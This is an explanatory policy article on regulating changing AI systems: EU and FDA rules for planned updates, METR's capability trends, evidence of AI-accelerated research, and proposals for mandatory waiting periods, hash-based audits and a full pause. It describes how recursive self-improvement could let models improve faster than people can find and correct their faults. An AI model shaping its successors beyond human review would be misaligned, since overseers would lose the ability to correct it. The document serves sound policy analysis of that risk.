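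In February 2020, before the law formally provided for such plans, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, but still only a small minority had a plan. Most devices on the list are for radiology, where typical planned changes are retraining on more images and adding support for new scanners. The guidance allows automatic updates, but the model in most authorised devices does not change until the manufacturer releases a new version.

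### Who approves a change, and when

The AI Act's exception for planned changes looks much like the American plan, but the two differ in who reads the plan before the product goes on sale.

| | Most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU | US medical devices with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the plan | The provider | The FDA |
| When | Before sale | Before sale |
| Who checks each planned change | The provider | The manufacturer, using the authorised protocol |
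| A major change outside the plan | A new assessment by the provider | A new submission to the FDA |
| In force | From 2 December 2027 | Since December 2022 |

Officials do not approve each update under either regime. Developers can retrain often because the slow human judgement happens once and later tests can run at the speed of the software. But a poor pass mark can let through every faulty version until someone changes the plan. The FDA's review makes this less likely because people with no stake in the product examine the protocol first. The agency could not realistically do the same for every hiring tool and credit model, and the EU would need many more qualified assessors to do so. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to more kinds of high-risk system later.

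Independent organisations called notified bodies already assess many medical devices under EU device law, and they will also check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. But Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the exception for planned changes fits with device law when a device keeps learning. A manufacturer with an FDA-authorised plan for updating its intensive-care alarm might therefore not know whether the same update needs a new assessment in Europe. The Commission could settle the question in guidance or through its new power to limit overlaps before the Act's duties for such devices begin in August 2028.

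## Proposals to slow automated AI development

AI companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. In policing and lending, systems shaped the data they later learned from. A model that does AI research can also shape its successor's code, the experiments behind its design and the tests it must pass. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If models improve faster than people can study them, people may no longer be able to find and correct their faults. Many of the companies' staff and some of their leaders therefore want to be able to slow this process.

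### A loop with three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work. The extra work raises the total research effort, though perhaps not in proportion, because researchers also need computer chips for their experiments. The extra effort then makes the next model more capable.

Whether progress speeds up depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement is $r$ times as large as the one before:

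$$g_{n+1} = r\,g_n$$

If $r$ is 0.8, each improvement is smaller than the last, and all of them together add up to five times the first. If $r$ is 1.2, the tenth improvement is about five times as large as the first, and growth continues until something else limits it. Nobody knows the real value of $r$. Davidson thinks AI has already made research about twice as fast without a shortage of chips slowing it down, but that such a shortage could still do so later.

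### Task length doubles every 3.6 months

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

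The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The irregularity is between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of current models.

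A bigger doubt is whether the trend in task length holds for work that a program cannot check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Choosing what to research next is also work that a program cannot check, so people may be needed for it for longer than the trend implies.

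### Evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

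OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as a full workday.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a better measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without help. OpenAI estimates that this share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

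These results fall far short of what METR's trend might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real research being much messier than a benchmark. This is a good reason not to read a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, although a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress.

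METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

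Another sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's base models, which have completed only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI published how well 13 of them predict a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This doesn't show how much of the acceleration is due to AI doing research, because more chips or better ideas from people would have the same effect.

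Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given two different accounts of AI's effect on its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October statement is the stronger evidence because it relied on an internal index of capability, while Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview. The two statements may also rest on different definitions, since "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI writing routine code to AI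 designing its successor alone.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "Frontier" means the most capable models at any given time.

The letter asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate, coordinated slowdown of automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argue that the world may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added in a personal comment that this approach works only internationally and that implementing it badly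 could make things worse.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two days before, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against slowing down.

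On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law with five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
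- **A speed limit.** A company would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The government could also block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. The US government has already intervened abruptly once, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, according to Parekh.

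Amodei notes that some risk assessment requirements already exist. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The federal law that Amodei outlines is still a proposal. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some similar measures, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes most of them.

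| Proposed as law | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders | Agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Government power to block training and release | Delayed its own next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models |
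| A wait of 60 to 90 days | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |

Anthropic moved the start of the training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety research. These measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can drop them.

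The wait applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, unlike a stock market circuit breaker. It also lasts long enough for people to examine the model, whereas a stock exchange's 350-microsecond speed bump is too short for human review.

### What happens during a wait

METR's trend gives a rough idea of how far AI advances in that time. A doubling every 3.6 months is a doubling about every 110 days, so over $d$ days task length grows by a factor of

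$$2^{d/110}$$

| Wait | Rise in task length | A 27-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 29 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 76% | 48 hours |

These figures assume that other developers keep advancing at the trend rate, so they show how far a company might fall behind if it alone waited. If a law made every leading company wait, the trend itself should slow.

The wait costs less progress than its length suggests, because the company's researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of $d$ days, the company then loses the equivalent of

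$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of research at the new speed. If the new model is 10 percent better for research, a 60-day wait costs about five and a half days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait costs 30 days. A waiting period therefore restrains a company most when its models improve in large jumps, which is also when people most need time to examine them.

Waiting periods for each new AI model add up. Two papers estimate the total delay using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

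| What the wait would delay | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The two sets of estimates are similar, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

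In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates suggest that his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not produce a delay that long. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for every new model. His proposed law could allow this, because it would let an agency lengthen the wait.

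Anthropic's delay of its training run seems to matter even less. Lifland says it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

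A delay can have benefits besides postponing dangerous capabilities. Amodei says this delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but six weeks of security work could still be worth much more than a delay of 2 to 3 days. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one.

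### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a few companies within it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether Anthropic should help decide how fast everyone may go. The company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and slowing the race would suit whoever was ahead.

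The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company can easily afford embedded evaluators and repeated risk assessments, while a small one might struggle. But the waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it mainly restrains the leaders and gives others time to catch up.

Amodei also asks for things that an industry seeking protection would normally resist. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that complies with the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Karpf objects to companies regulating themselves, not to regulation itself. His objection supports giving the decisions to a public body, whose independence would depend on the details of the law.

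### Competitors and China

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Anthropic's own choice shows this pressure, because it adopted a 14-day wait after its chief executive, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread voluntarily, partly because recruits favour companies that adopt them. He tells people who join Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies often become more interested in it. That may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to work for a wait that delays progress by months, which is a good argument for a law that applies to every American company at once.

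An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways, including tighter controls on AI chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument holds only while the lead is longer than the delay. Lifland agrees that a 60-to-90-day wait is a good first step, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

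### Checking that a company has waited

A regulator cannot easily see which model a company's researchers are using. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a partial solution based on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single number in a model changes its hash. The company would send an auditor the hash of each new version during training. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already causing damage and the new version could counter it.

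The hash shows which version of the model the company registered and when, without revealing the model. To learn what staff did with it, an auditor would also need either reliable records of its use or evaluators inside the company.

Someone must also decide which models are capable enough to need a wait. A company could avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count. Under annawang's proposal, the wait applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up and eventually trigger the rule. This still requires measuring capability, which METR says is getting harder.

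METR's work at Anthropic also shows how little outsiders may be able to confirm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow the field down. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on removed material, but readers have to trust its judgement. A government agency with legal access and a duty of secrecy could check the same evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the agency.

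### Those who want a full pause

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) responds to the 14-day wait by supposing that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

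The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland says the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would be followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay in front. Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that reach certain levels of capability, because the science of assessing a model's risk is too weak to avoid disputed judgements.

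Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The first argument is weaker against Lifland's plan than against an unconditional stop, because Lifland's plan would end the pause if China kept racing. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If an extra year or two is enough, a longer waiting period and strict testing might provide it. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make such AI safe with high confidence. If he is right, every waiting period proposed so far is far too short.
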